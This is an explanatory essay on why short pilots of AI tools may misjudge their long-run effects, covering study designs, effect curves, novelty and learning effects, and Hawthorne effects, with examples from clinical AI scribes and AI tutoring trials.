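# How much short deployment pilots tell us about the long-run effects of AI

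## What does a short pilot measure?

In a deployment pilot, an organisation uses an AI system in real work on a small scale and for a limited time, to decide whether to expand its use. A hospital might give a few dozen doctors a program that drafts their notes, or an online shop might show a new chatbot to a tenth of its customers. After some weeks, the organisation compares the results with those from before the pilot, or with those of people who didn't have the tool. It then decides whether to keep the tool, and that decision often holds for years.

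The number that matters for such a decision is the long-run effect, meaning the effect on all eventual users once their behaviour has settled. A pilot measures the average effect on its participants, during the weeks they took part, with the version of the tool they had. The two effects may agree, but a pilot can also overstate a benefit, understate it, or miss a harm altogether.

### The common designs

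Ambient AI scribes listen to a medical consultation and draft the clinical note. They are a useful example because health systems have piloted them in several ways.

The simplest pilot design is a before-and-after comparison. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* (Olson, Meeker and colleagues, 2025) surveyed clinicians at six US health systems before they received an AI scribe and again after 30 days. Among the 186 clinicians in the main analysis, the share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8%, a drop of 13.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.5 to 19.7). The interval allows for chance in which clinicians ended up in the sample. If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals computed this way would contain the true change over 30 days among clinicians like these. Even a very narrow interval would therefore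 give no information about burnout at month twelve.

Olson and colleagues had no control group, meaning a comparable set of people who go without the tool over the same period. Anything else that changed during the month, such as a lighter clinic schedule, therefore counts towards the scribe's apparent effect. A difference-in-differences analysis partly corrects for this by subtracting the change among non-users from the change among users over the same weeks. In *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency*, the median time that pilot clinicians spent in the patient record fell from 22.2 to 20.2 minutes per appointment, while for control clinicians it fell from 24.2 to 23.8. Subtracting the control group's 0.4-minute drop from the pilot group's 2.0-minute drop gives an estimated saving of about 1.6 minutes from the scribe. This estimate is valid only if both groups would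 have changed by the same amount without the tool, which is sometimes doubtful. The same pilot clinicians initially took a median of 24.4 hours to close an encounter's paperwork, compared with 16.9 hours for the controls, so they had more room to speed up even without the scribe.

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the tool, so the groups differ at the outset only by luck, and researchers can attribute the later difference between them to the tool. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the economic evidence, distinguishes laboratory experiments, which isolate a mechanism under controlled conditions, from field experiments, which capture behaviour in actual work. Randomised pilots are field experiments. For *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), researchers randomly assigned 238 physicians to one of two scribes or to usual care for two months. With the scribe Nabla, time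 spent writing notes fell by 9.5% relative to the control group, with a confidence interval from 1.8% to 17.2%. With Microsoft's DAX Copilot it fell by 1.7%, with an interval from a 9.4% fall to a 5.9% rise, so that scribe may have saved a useful amount of time, made no difference, or added a little. Physicians used the scribes in only about a third of their visits. The percentages therefore describe the effect of having a scribe available for two months at that level of use, and they could change if physicians used the scribes much more or much less in the second year.

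An online A/B test is a randomised trial in which a website or app shows one version to some users and another to the rest, and the company compares clicks, purchases or return visits. These tests are cheap enough to run in bulk. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a one-day workshop with 26 experts from online platforms and universities, estimates that each platform with over ten million monthly users runs 10,000 to more than 100,000 a year. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) analyses seven experiments in which one online retailer added generative AI to different parts of its business. Most of them raised sales in the short run. Whether the gains last depends partly on whether rivals adopt similar tools and compete the advantage away. Randomising one retailer's customers cannot measure this effect, because both groups shop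 in the same market.

In a staged rollout, everyone eventually gets the tool, but at different dates. If groups switch over in steps and in random order, the rollout is called a stepped-wedge trial. Rethinking Clinical Trials, a website on trials in routine care, summarises one that UW Health in Wisconsin ran over 24 weeks, in which 66 providers were randomly assigned to receive an AI scribe at week 1, 7 or 13. According to *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations*, the team chose this design because giving the software to all providers at once was impractical. The University of California, San Francisco also introduced scribes in stages, offering them to 2,018 attending physicians, but *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* reports that the physicians chose when to start. Without a random order, a comparison of early and late starters there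 mixes the effect of the scribe with whatever made some doctors keener than others.

### How long studies last

Sigerson and colleagues report that online experiments typically last from three days to three months. Social media companies can sometimes finish in under a week because people return daily, whereas travel sites have to wait for people to book trips. At least seven platforms have run some single-feature experiments for three months or more. But the participants agreed that the outcomes their companies care about, which managers track quarterly or yearly, take too long to observe in an ordinary experiment. Companies therefore usually run a short experiment and extrapolate from it.

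Medical trials run longer, though perhaps not by as much as one would expect. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* (Ong, Ang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 randomised trials of AI in heart medicine. Follow-up lasted less than twelve months in 65% of them. A significant benefit on the main outcome was reported in 22 trials, but that outcome was mostly an intermediate step in care, such as how quickly staff obtained a heart scan. Heart disease develops over decades, so less than a year of such measurements is weak evidence about patients' health.

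Studies of chatbots are shorter still. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) discusses controlled trials as examples of *longitudinal* research, which follows the same people over time. Those trials lasted three to twelve weeks. *Facilitating Longitudinal Interaction Studies of AI Systems* (Long, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that many evaluations in user-interface research consist of a single session.

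Long-term evidence is also scarce for office work. *Generative AI in Knowledge Work* (2026), a study of how employees took to Microsoft's Copilot assistant, says that existing results come mostly from single cases or small experimental comparisons, and that controlled long-term studies of representative samples are still missing. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review, says that most experimental evidence on generative AI and human skill comes from short tasks, educational settings or single occupations.

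### The effect as a curve

A statement such as "the tool saves 9% of working time" leaves out how long people had been using it. Time in a pilot can be measured as exposure time, which is how long a given person or site has been using the tool, or as calendar time, which is the date. *Analysis of Stepped-Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials when treatment effects vary* (Lee, Turner and Kenny, 2024) gives examples of effects that depend on each. Physicians on a hospital ward may get better at giving a new treatment as their exposure time increases. A programme to prevent heat stroke may do more good in the hotter months, regardless of when a site joined.

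When everyone starts using a tool on the same day, a pilot can't separate the effects of time since adoption from those of the calendar date. Suppose the benefit of a scribe shrinks in week six. Users may have tired of it, or winter flu season may have filled the clinics with short visits in which a scribe saves little time. A control group accounts for calendar changes that affect both groups equally, but not for changes in how much the scribe helps. A staged rollout can separate the two explanations because, on any given date, some groups have used the scribe longer than others. At the start of week 13 in the Wisconsin trial, one group had used it for twelve weeks, another for six, and the last was just starting. By the end of the trial, the groups had used it for 24, 18 and 12 weeks.

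The natural way to express the result is as a curve of effect size against exposure time. *Analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials* (Kenny, Voldal and colleagues, 2021) calls this the effect curve and defines a time-averaged effect as the area under it between two exposure times, divided by the length of the interval. A pilot that pools all its weeks into one figure reports such an average over the earliest part of the curve.

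Analysts can lose the advantage of a staged rollout by choosing a model that assumes, as many do, that a tool has its full effect at once and keeps it. Kenny and colleagues showed that when this assumption is false, the estimate is a weighted sum of the effects at different exposure times, with most of the weight on the earliest. A study that runs for months can therefore still mostly measure the tool's early effects. In one version of the analysis, with four starting groups and five measurement points, the weights from shortest to longest exposure are 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and zero. In other versions the longest exposures get negative weights, so the estimate can be negative even for a tool that never does harm.

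### A worked example

Suppose the effect of a tool after *e* weeks of use is

effect(*e*) = *a* + *b* · exp(−*e*/*k*)

Here *a* is the settled effect, *b* is how far the effect on the first day lies above or below it, and *k* sets how quickly the difference dies away. Averaged over a pilot of *T* weeks, this gives

pilot average = *a* + *b* · (*k*/*T*) · (1 − exp(−*T*/*k*))

With *k* = 6 weeks and an 8-week pilot, the factor that multiplies *b* is 0.55, so the pilot's average still includes more than half of the first-day deviation.

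The curve is a simplification, but some evidence supports it. In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) separated the effect Google observes during a search advertising experiment from the final effect once users have changed their behaviour. Sigerson and colleagues say that a simple exponential curve, steep at first and then level, approximates Google's results on the number of adverts well. The speed is plausible too. With *k* at 6 weeks, half of the deviation is gone after about four weeks, and workshop participants reported that changes to how social media platforms rank content take around a month to reach half of their long-run effect on daily use.

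One imaginary tool, with *a* = 4% and *b* = 10%, starts very well and then fades. This is a novelty effect, a change in behaviour because a tool is new. Another, with *a* = 8% and *b* = −10%, starts badly and improves, as happens with a learning effect, when users need time to find out how to use a tool.

| Weeks of use | Fading tool | Slow starter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.0% | −2.0% |
| 4 | 9.1% | 2.9% |
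| 8 (pilot ends) | 6.6% | 5.4% |
| 16 | 4.7% | 7.3% |
| 26 | 4.1% | 7.9% |
| **Average over the 8-week pilot** | **9.5%** | **2.5%** |
| **Settled effect** | **4.0%** | **8.0%** |

The fading tool is ahead on every day of the pilot, so an organisation that piloted both would buy it. The slow starter overtakes it shortly before week ten, less than two weeks after the pilot ends, and in the long run provides twice the benefit.

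Discarding the early data only partly corrects the error. If the organisation used only the last two weeks of the pilot, it would measure 7.1% for the fading tool and 4.9% for the slow starter. These figures are closer to the settled effects but still rank the tools in the wrong order. To measure an effect within one percentage point of the settled one, the organisation would have to ignore roughly the first 14 weeks. If it averaged from the first day instead, it would need about 60 weeks of data. Adding participants would not help, because a larger sample would only narrow the confidence interval around the fading tool's measured effect of 9.5%, and its settled effect is 4%.

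Both curves are invented and deliberately stark. Most participants in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues report did not see early gains turning into later losses as a common problem. They did accept that the size of an effect can change enough to alter a decision, and the example relies only on a change in size.

A harm that starts late is harder to deal with. Suppose that in week 26 people begin to let the fading tool's mistakes through, and that this lowers the tool's effect by 6 percentage points from then on. The settled effect is now a loss of 2%. The eight-week pilot still shows a gain of 9.5%, and it would show the same gain with 80 participants or 80,000, because the harm has not happened to anyone by week eight. A larger sample does help with a harm that is rare but occurs from the start. Fitting a curve to the eight weeks of data and extending it would not help either, since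 the data contain no information about what happens in week 26.

### Four sources of the gap

A short pilot estimates a tool's effect in the first weeks of use, on people who chose or were chosen to take part and know they are being studied, with the tool and workplace as they are at the time. The long-run effect is the effect of settled use, outside a study, on everyone who eventually gets the tool, with the tool and workplace as they are by then. Apart from chance error, the gap between the two has four parts: time, observation, selection, and changes in the tool or its setting.

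All four are visible in the before-and-after study by Olson and colleagues. The study stopped at 30 days. The clinicians did not answer anonymously, and local teams prompted them to complete the surveys, so knowing they were being studied could have changed their behaviour (the Hawthorne effect). Selection, a difference between the people, sites or tasks in a study and those the result is meant for, could enter twice, because the clinicians were volunteers and only 272 of the 451 participants completed both surveys. The vendor confirmed that every site used the same version of the scribe throughout the nine-month project, which makes the result easier to interpret but ties it to one version of a product that its maker will keep changing. The fall in burnout could still be real, because each of the four effects could be small and some could cancel each other out.

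The effects of time and selection interact, so we can't measure each separately and add them up. Suppose volunteers gain 10% from a tool in the early weeks and 8% once settled, while ordinary staff gain 2% early and 6% once settled. If the pilot uses volunteers but nearly all the eventual users are ordinary staff, the pilot measures 10%, the long-run effect is about 6%, and the gap is about 4 points. An analyst who follows the volunteers for a year will see their gain fall by 2 points and attribute the other 2 to selection. An analyst who instead runs a second short pilot with ordinary staff will attribute 8 points to selection, which means the effect must then rise by 4 points over time. Both calculations are correct, but the first shows the gain shrinking over time, while for most of the people who will use the tool it grows.

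Changes in the tool can similarly send users part of the way back to the start of the curve, because a new version may give them something new to learn or be excited about. If a vendor shipped a major update every three months and each one completely restarted the six-week curve, about 40% of the first-day deviation would remain in the average over each cycle, and users would keep approaching the settled effect but never stay at it.

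## Do effects fade once an AI tool is no longer new?

People use a new tool more at first because they are curious about it, and some also put more effort into the task they use it for. They may also rate it higher because they expect a new product to be better than the old one. Any benefit that depended on this curiosity or expectation disappears when they wear off.

A tool's newness can also lower a pilot's results. In the first weeks, users don't know which tasks the tool does well, how to word a request or when to distrust an answer, and they have given up a routine that worked. A teacher who spends ten minutes getting thirty students logged in has less time to teach, but the loss shrinks once the class knows the procedure. Long and colleagues add that people customise AI tools over time and find uses that the designers didn't plan.

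Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock (2026), in *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes*, isolated the effect of expectation. They gave 48 people pairs of mice, keyboards, search engines and AI chatbots. The tools in each pair worked identically and differed only in cosmetic features and in whether they were labeled old or new. Up to 77% of participants preferred the "new" version, and they rated the search engine up to 7.1% higher when it was labeled new. The label affected performance less. People missed 9.7% fewer targets with the "new" mouse and had error rates up to 7.2% lower on the "new" keyboard, but their speed changed little. Novelty is therefore more likely to bias a pilot that asks users whether they like a tool than one that measures their work. The experiment covered only first impressions, so how long the label's effect lasts is unknown.

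### How to separate novelty from learning

An analyst can start by plotting the effect curve, which shows the gap between users and a control group for each week of exposure. The control group matters because people often get better at a repeated task even without the tool, and that improvement can be mistaken for the effect of learning to use it.

A falling curve suggests novelty and a rising one suggests learning, but the two can run together and partly cancel. Suppose a tool's settled benefit is 5%. Excitement adds 8 points on the first day and fades quickly, while inexperience takes away 6 points and fades more slowly. After *e* weeks of use,

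effect(*e*) = 5 + 8 · exp(−*e*/2) − 6 · exp(−*e*/6)

| Weeks of use | Added by excitement | Lost to inexperience | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 7.0% |
| 2 | 2.9 | 4.3 | 3.6% |
| 4 | 1.1 | 3.1 | 3.0% |
| 6 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 3.2% |
| 12 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 4.2% |
| 26 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 4.9% |

The benefit drops from 7% to 3% over a four-week pilot, then climbs back towards 5%, because by week four most of the excitement has gone and users are still learning. A manager who saw only the pilot would probably conclude that the benefit was fading. The manager couldn't predict the recovery from the pilot data, because a tool with a settled benefit of 3% and no learning effect could produce much the same drop.

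Other measurements can help separate the effects of novelty from those of learning. If people rate the tool as less interesting each week and open it less often, but also get faster at a standard task with it, novelty is probably fading while learning continues. An organisation can also train a randomly chosen half of the participants before the pilot begins. If inexperience is holding results back, the trained half will get better results at first, and the other half will catch up.

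Another check compares new and established users on the same date. Suppose people in their first week gain 9% from a tool and people in their third month gain 4%. The season and the software version can't explain the gap, but selection might, because the earliest users were probably the keenest, and anyone who disliked the tool may have stopped using it by the third month. Random start dates, as in the staged rollouts described earlier, prevent the keenest users from starting first, but dropouts can still bias the comparison unless the analyst keeps counting them. Even then, the comparison shows how the effect changes with exposure, but not how much of the change is due to novelty and how much to learning.

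### Study length in research on education

In the 1980s, the American educational psychologist Richard Clark argued that computers help students partly because they are new. He thought that students try harder with an unfamiliar medium and that the advantage shrinks as they get used to it. He pointed to reviews of computer-based teaching in which shorter studies had found larger gains. Not every review fits this idea. Kulik, Kulik and Cohen (1980), in *Effectiveness of Computer-based College Teaching*, pooled 59 evaluations and found small gains in achievement. The findings had little relationship to the design features of the experiments.

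Recent meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, also disagree about whether the effects of chatbots fade. *Chatbots im Unterricht* (2024), a German summary for teachers from Clearing House Unterricht, breaks down a 2023 meta-analysis by Deng and Yu by study length. The average gain was 0.78 standard deviations (a measure of how widely students' scores are spread) in studies shorter than a week, 1.06 in those under five weeks, 0.56 in those under ten weeks and 0.60 in longer ones. The differences were not statistically significant, and the last group contained only two results. Another meta-analysis, of 24 randomised studies, found stronger effects in short interventions than in long ones. A co-author told Tech & Learning, in *Do ChatGPT-Style AI ChatBots Help Students Learn?*, that excitement about chatbots had temporarily raised students' interest, motivation and performance.

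Two larger and later analyses instead found larger effects where students used AI for longer. *A Meta-Analysis of LLM Effects on Students across Qualification, Socialisation, and Subjectification* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) pooled 133 studies and found an average effect of 1.02 for interventions longer than eight weeks, compared with 0.39 for those lasting one to four weeks. *LLAMA LIMA* (Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues, 2026) is a meta-analysis of generative AI in mathematics learning that is updated every two months. Its November 2026 version covers 37 studies and finds an average gain of 0.52. It estimates a gain of 0.39 after one hour of sessions and a further 0.14 each time the hours double, which would make the gain about 0.81 after eight hours.

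These comparisons are weak evidence for or against a novelty effect, because the long studies differ from the short ones in much more than length. For example, Strohmaier and colleagues found an average gain of 0.68 where AI supplemented a teacher's instruction and 0.09 where it replaced the teacher. They tested each study characteristic separately, so if the longer programmes also tended to have more involvement from teachers, some of the apparent benefit of extra hours could come from the teaching.

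A test score also reflects everything a student has learned so far, so a long study can find a larger effect than a short one even if the tool has stopped helping. Suppose a tutor adds 0.06 standard deviations of learning in week one, 0.05 in week two and so on, until it adds 0.01 in week six and nothing afterwards. A four-week study would find a total gain of 0.18, and an otherwise identical eight-week study would find 0.21, even though the tutor added nothing in the last two weeks. To detect the decline, researchers would have to test students several times and compare how much each group had learned between tests.

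The literature also has quality problems. Strohmaier and colleagues report that journal editors retracted one of the most cited meta-analyses of ChatGPT and learning in April 2026, and that an audit of 14 meta-analyses on AI in education found serious faults in all of them. Such faults could easily produce modest differences between short and long studies.

### The AI tutor trials of 2026

Individual trials compare students who have the tool with similar students who don't, which avoids some of these problems. How much they can show about novelty effects depends on how long students used the tool and how often researchers tested them.

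Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, and randomly assigned some of them access to AI. Those with access scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on a test straight afterwards and 0.21 higher a week later, with no AI available for either test. The second result shows that students remembered part of what they had learned in one session, but not whether AI would help as much in their twentieth, which a school would need to know before adopting it. Among students who had AI write for them, the gains faded. If more students started doing this over a semester, the average benefit could fall for reasons unrelated to novelty.

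The trial in Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) lasted eight weeks. Google and its partner Fab AI enrolled 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classrooms in Sierra Leone, and randomly assigned half the classrooms in each school and grade to use Google's Gemini in half their lessons. At the end, students in those classrooms were 0.258 standard deviations ahead, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.027 to 0.488. The central estimate would move a student from the 50th to the 60th percentile. The classrooms used Gemini for about 15 hours on average, although the researchers had asked for only 12.

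Teachers said that students rushed to class and pressed for more time with Gemini. Google considers the heavy use as promising as the test results, and it may be, but students would also behave this way if much of the effect came from novelty. The researchers tested students only before and after the eight weeks, so they can't tell whether the lessons in week eight helped as much as those in week one. Their estimate of a gain of 0.016 standard deviations per hour of use doesn't settle this, because it is close to the total gain divided by the average number of hours and would look the same if most of the learning had happened in the first few sessions. Google also switched to a newer Gemini model for the last three weeks, so even weekly tests would have mixed the effects of the students' growing experience and the new model. Google describes such rapid trials as a complement to the longer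 research needed to study sustained effects.

Two other trials found gains of similar size. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), students in classes with AI tools designed by their instructors gained 0.32 standard deviations on assessments that ruled out help from AI, mostly supervised written exams. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), pupils in England who had access to an AI tutor while revising for science exams gained 0.33 standard deviations on a final test, though 31% of those who had taken the first test missed the final one. Each figure is a total at the end of the trial so, like the Sierra Leone result, it would be the same whether the benefit came early, late or steadily.

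Much longer trials exist, but the students in them used AI very little. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed students for two years in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Randomly chosen students practised mathematics on the Khan Academy website with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, during daily remedial sessions. Over a school year they gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations, which the abstract compares to the gain from Khan Academy without AI. According to LA School Report, nearly all the students tried Khanmigo at least once, but "engagement was thin".

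The gap between the two results, 0.26 after eight weeks in Sierra Leone and less than 0.1 after a school year in Tennessee, could be due entirely to how much the students used AI, even if the effect of AI tutoring doesn't fade. The Sierra Leone students used Gemini in pairs, in lessons that their teachers had built around it, whereas the Tennessee students could ignore Khanmigo and mostly did. Curiosity may well have led the Tennessee students to try Khanmigo and then faded, but showing that would require a week-by-week record of how often they used it.

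Low use also means that a long trial can contain very little exposure. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) covers two randomised trials in which elementary school students had dedicated session time for an AI literacy tutor. Nearly half of those who worked without a human tutor never used the platform, and the rest averaged two to five minutes a week. Human tutors who encouraged the students raised weekly use by only one to four minutes. A child who uses the platform for two minutes a week needs 30 weeks, most of a school year, to reach one hour. That child is still a beginner, and there has been little time for novelty to fade or learning to develop.

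### Studies that measured repeatedly

In a three-week study from 2024, 12 people used a generative AI workflow to help write about science. They rated it as more useful after an initial phase of exploring what it could do, mainly because they had learned to customise the prompts. This is an early example of perceived usefulness rising as novelty faded. But the study was very small and relied on users' own ratings, the kind of measure Ma and colleagues found most sensitive to a "new" label.

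*Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2026) measured performance every day for four weeks on two exercises, wall-sits and crunches, which participants did until they could not continue. Before each exercise, one group watched a short AI-generated video that showed their own face on a fitter person's body. The control group received only ordinary instructions.

The researchers tested whether the video group was still ahead in the final week, and whether its lead was at least as large as in the first week. A tool whose effect faded but didn't disappear would pass the first test and fail the second. In the final week, the video group's improvement since day one exceeded the control group's by 31 percentage points on wall-sits and 28 on crunches, so the advantage had lasted. The lead on both exercises was about 13 points larger than in the first week, but the standard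 errors were 15 and 9 points, so it could have grown, stayed level or shrunk.

Interest and enjoyment in the video group peaked around days five to seven and then fell towards the control group's level. One participant lost interest because the videos were repetitive. A pilot that measured only enjoyment would have suggested that the tool's effect was fading, even though the video group was still ahead of the control group on the exercises. According to He and colleagues, people may by then have adopted the fitter version of themselves as a personal standard and no longer needed the excitement of the video.

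Dropout weakened the study, since only 15 of the 31 participants were still active at the end. In the control group, those who finished had started out more motivated than those who left, which probably made it harder for the video group to come out ahead. The design could also have missed an immediate boost from the videos, because the researchers measured improvement from day one, when the video group had already watched a video before exercising.

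Sigerson and colleagues report that most participants in a workshop agreed that the size of an effect commonly changes after the first few days of an experiment. Participants disagreed about how often this would change a decision. One online platform discards data from those days to avoid novelty effects, while some participants thought the decision would usually be the same.

An experiment at Pinterest shows how both views can be reasonable. The company tested a badge that raised the number of daily users by 7% soon after the experiment began, but the effect later fell by almost two thirds, to 2.5%. A company willing to launch any feature that brought in more users would have launched the badge based on either figure. If the badge had needed a 5% gain to justify its costs, the early figure would have led to the wrong choice.

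Effects can also grow for years after a tool appears. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Cosyn and Kurd-Misto, 2026) analysed ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics programme. It compared the time students spent on word problems, which a chatbot can easily answer, with their time on interactive graph problems, which are harder to give to one. After ChatGPT's release, college students' learning time on the word problems fell by 2.8% per quarter, for a total decline of 26.9% after eleven quarters. At that rate, a study of the first two quarters would have found a drop of about 5.5%.

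This curve follows calendar time, so it isn't strictly a learning effect. The growth probably comes partly from more students starting to use chatbots each quarter, partly from the chatbots getting better, and partly from individual students relying on them more. An eight-week pilot with a fixed group of students and one version of a chatbot would have missed the first two causes and captured at most the beginning of the third.

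## Do people work differently because they are being studied?

People who know researchers are studying them may take more care, follow rules more closely or try to produce the result they think the researchers want. These changes, called Hawthorne effects, come from being studied rather than from the tool, so they can end with the pilot even if people keep using the tool for years.

### The Hawthorne experiments

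The Hawthorne effect is named after the Hawthorne Works, a telephone equipment factory near Chicago. In 1924 its owner, Western Electric, and the US National Research Council began testing whether better lighting raised output. Engineers varied the artificial light in departments where women assembled telephone relays and wound coils of wire, and told the workers about each change. In the final phase they blacked out one room's windows and lowered the light in steps, from 11.5 foot-candles to 1.4. Later experiments, which ran until 1932, varied conditions such as rest breaks and working hours. In the textbook account, output rose after every change, even when the light got dimmer, because the workers were responding to the attention.

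Levitt and List (2009), in *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*, recovered the lighting data, which most experts thought were lost, and formally analysed them for the first time. They found that the textbook account was wrong. Output did jump when the lighting changed, but the engineers made every change on a Monday, and output jumped just as much on Mondays when the lighting stayed the same.

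The longer-term pattern was also misleading, because the summer drop in output was probably seasonal. In the first year, output in all three rooms rose about 10% and then fell back when the experiments paused for the summer, which looks like a Hawthorne effect. In the second year, only one room was still in the experiment. Its output rose to about 20% above the starting level, but output in the other two rooms rose too, and all three fell again in the summer.

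Levitt and List did find hints of a smaller effect. Output was 3–4% higher during the experiments than before they began, after allowing for the general upward trend. This difference vanished when they added stricter controls for room and month, so output didn't change suddenly when experiments started or stopped. A slower response remains possible.

### How large is the effect?

In *The Hawthorne Effect* (2007), McCarney, Warner and colleagues tested the effect by randomising how much attention people received. In a trial of the herbal extract Ginkgo biloba in 176 people with dementia, they assigned half to full assessments at the start and after two, four and six months. The others had a short assessment at the start and a full one at six months. At the end, the closely followed group scored 2.0 points better on a 70-point test of cognition (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 3.9), a difference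 about as large as the benefit that trials have found for standard dementia drugs.

Part of the difference could come from practice, since the closely followed group had taken the test more often, although the researchers changed the word lists each time. The researchers who scored the test also knew which group each person was in. The closely followed patients rated their own quality of life 1.4 points lower, on a scale from 13 to 52, so the extra attention didn't improve everything. If researchers running an AI pilot interviewed users every two weeks but contacted the control group only at the end, they could find similar differences even if the tool did nothing.

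*Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* (McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne, 2014) covers 19 studies designed to measure the effect. Across the 14 with yes-or-no outcomes, the pooled odds ratio was 1.17 (1.06 to 1.30), enough to raise the share of people who do something from 50% to about 54%. The odds ratio was 1.21 (1.03 to 1.41) in studies where people were observed or knew of the study, but only 1.06 (0.98 to 1.14) in the randomised trials.

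The results varied so much that the average is of little use for correcting a pilot's findings. When hospitals announced that someone would be observing hand hygiene in intensive care, use of antiseptic hand rub rose from 29% to 45% of the occasions that called for it. Ten paediatricians prescribed unnecessary antibiotics in 46% of viral cases when nobody was recording them and in 17% when researchers were. Yet obstetricians' estimates of babies' weights were no more accurate during a study than before it, perhaps because effort makes less difference to that task.

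The large effects on clinicians come from observational comparisons, which other changes could have distorted. Three studies of health professionals that used control groups found no effect, but at least two only asked doctors to fill in a questionnaire or review cases, which is much less intrusive than having someone watch them. McCambridge and colleagues conclude that there is no single Hawthorne effect and that researchers should specify which influence they mean.

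### Which influences cancel out in a trial?

People often lump together three influences on a pilot: participants are watched, they guess what the researchers hope for, and they get extra help from the project team.

In a randomised trial, being watched affects both arms, provided researchers measure them in the same way and equally often. If it improves both arms by the same amount, the improvement cancels out when the analyst subtracts one arm's results from the other's. It doesn't cancel out in a before-and-after study where researchers take the baseline from old records and then watch people use the tool.

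When participants guess what the researchers hope to find, the effect on their behavior cancels out between the arms of a trial only if they don't know which arm they are in. In most AI trials they do know, and the researchers' hopes are easy to guess. People using the tool may try harder to make it succeed, or rate it generously. People in the control arm may lose interest, or may work harder to show that they don't need AI. These reactions can bias the result in either direction.

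Extra training and support usually go only to the AI arm, so comparing the arms doesn't cancel out their effects. In a 2026 trial of AI-supported teaching for medical interns, *Faculty-supervised AI-supported BOPPPS-CBL and performance on a simulated neurological-emergency assessment*, teachers in the AI arm also monitored the interns' exchanges with the AI and corrected wrong or unsafe answers. The researchers matched scheduled teaching time between the arms, but they still attribute the result to the whole package rather than to the AI's feedback. Such support biases a pilot's estimate of long-run effects if the hospital withdraws it afterward, but a hospital that keeps the same level of support can expect the package's effect to continue.

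### Why clinicians usually know which arm they are in

In a drug trial, a dummy pill can keep patients and doctors from knowing who is getting the treatment, which is known as blinding. Clinicians have to see an AI tool's advice to use it, so they know whether they have the tool.

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinicians at 16 Kenyan clinics to work with or without an AI assistant. The assistant checked the clinician's notes during the consultation and showed a green, yellow or red signal with its advice. The clinicians couldn't be blinded, but the patients didn't know which arm they were in, and neither did the research assistants who phoned them after 3 and 14 days. The doctors who judged whether treatment had failed worked from summaries that left out the clinician's arm. These precautions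 prevent biased reporting and judging of outcomes, but they can't stop clinicians from working differently because they are being studied.

A placebo is sometimes possible for software that marks medical images. *Assessing the Impact of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Model for Intracranial Aneurysm Detection*, a 2024 trial protocol, compares real AI with a sham version so that radiologists don't know which one they have. According to the protocol, clinicians in unblinded trials may feel pressure to outperform the AI or rely on it too much. It also says that only two blinded randomised trials of medical AI had appeared by then. A sham chatbot or AI scribe would be much harder to build, because users would notice useless output at once, and plausible but wrong output could harm patients.

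### How an observed control arm can hide a benefit

Being watched may bias a study's estimate of an AI tool's effect even when researchers watch both arms equally. Suppose that doctors normally follow a guideline in 60% of cases and that an AI reminder prevents half of their lapses. In a study, the doctors also take more care, which alone prevents half of their lapses. If the reminder still prevents half of the remaining lapses, it raises adherence from 80% to 90% in the study, but would raise it from 60% to 80% in normal practice.

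| | Without AI | With AI | Benefit of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine work | 60% | 80% | 20 points |
| During the study | 80% | 90% | 10 points |

A randomised trial would find a benefit of 10 points, half of what the tool would achieve in routine work, because doctors who are being watched make fewer mistakes for it to prevent. A before-and-after study with a baseline from routine records would compare 60% with 90% and overstate the benefit at 30 points, because it would also count the improvement that came from being watched.

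Being studied may have led medical practices to vaccinate more people in a 2015 trial of posters and pamphlets promoting flu vaccination in doctors' waiting rooms. Vaccination rose in both the intervention and control groups, while public health data showed a fall. This discrepancy led the researchers to write *Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care* (Berkhout, Berbra and colleagues, 2022). If the trial had prompted the control practices to vaccinate more people, any benefit of the posters would have been harder to detect.

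The Kenyan clinics already had regular audits, peer review and performance feedback. Treatment failed for about 2% of patients in both arms, with no significant difference after adjustment. Agweyu and colleagues think these checks probably left less room for the AI to help. The checks are permanent, so a small benefit could be the true long-run effect in these clinics and still understate how much the AI would help in clinics without them.

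### The same radiologists in a study and in practice

People can perform worse in a study than in their ordinary work. In *The "laboratory" effect*, Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008) asked nine experienced radiologists to re-read mammograms they had read in the clinic, mixed with others they hadn't seen. The radiologists had performed significantly better in the clinic, and their results had varied less between radiologists. One plausible reason is that no patient's care depended on the answers in the laboratory.

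In a later study, *Screening Mammography* (2013), Soh, Lee and colleagues gave ten expert readers sets of 200 examinations that the readers had already reported in an Australian screening programme. The readers tended to detect more cancers under test conditions, the opposite of the earlier result, though the difference was not statistically significant. Their test decisions agreed with their original ones almost as well as two readings under identical test conditions agreed with each other. Soh and colleagues point out that the radiologists in the earlier study had computer-aided diagnosis in the clinic but not in the laboratory, which could explain why they did better in the clinic.

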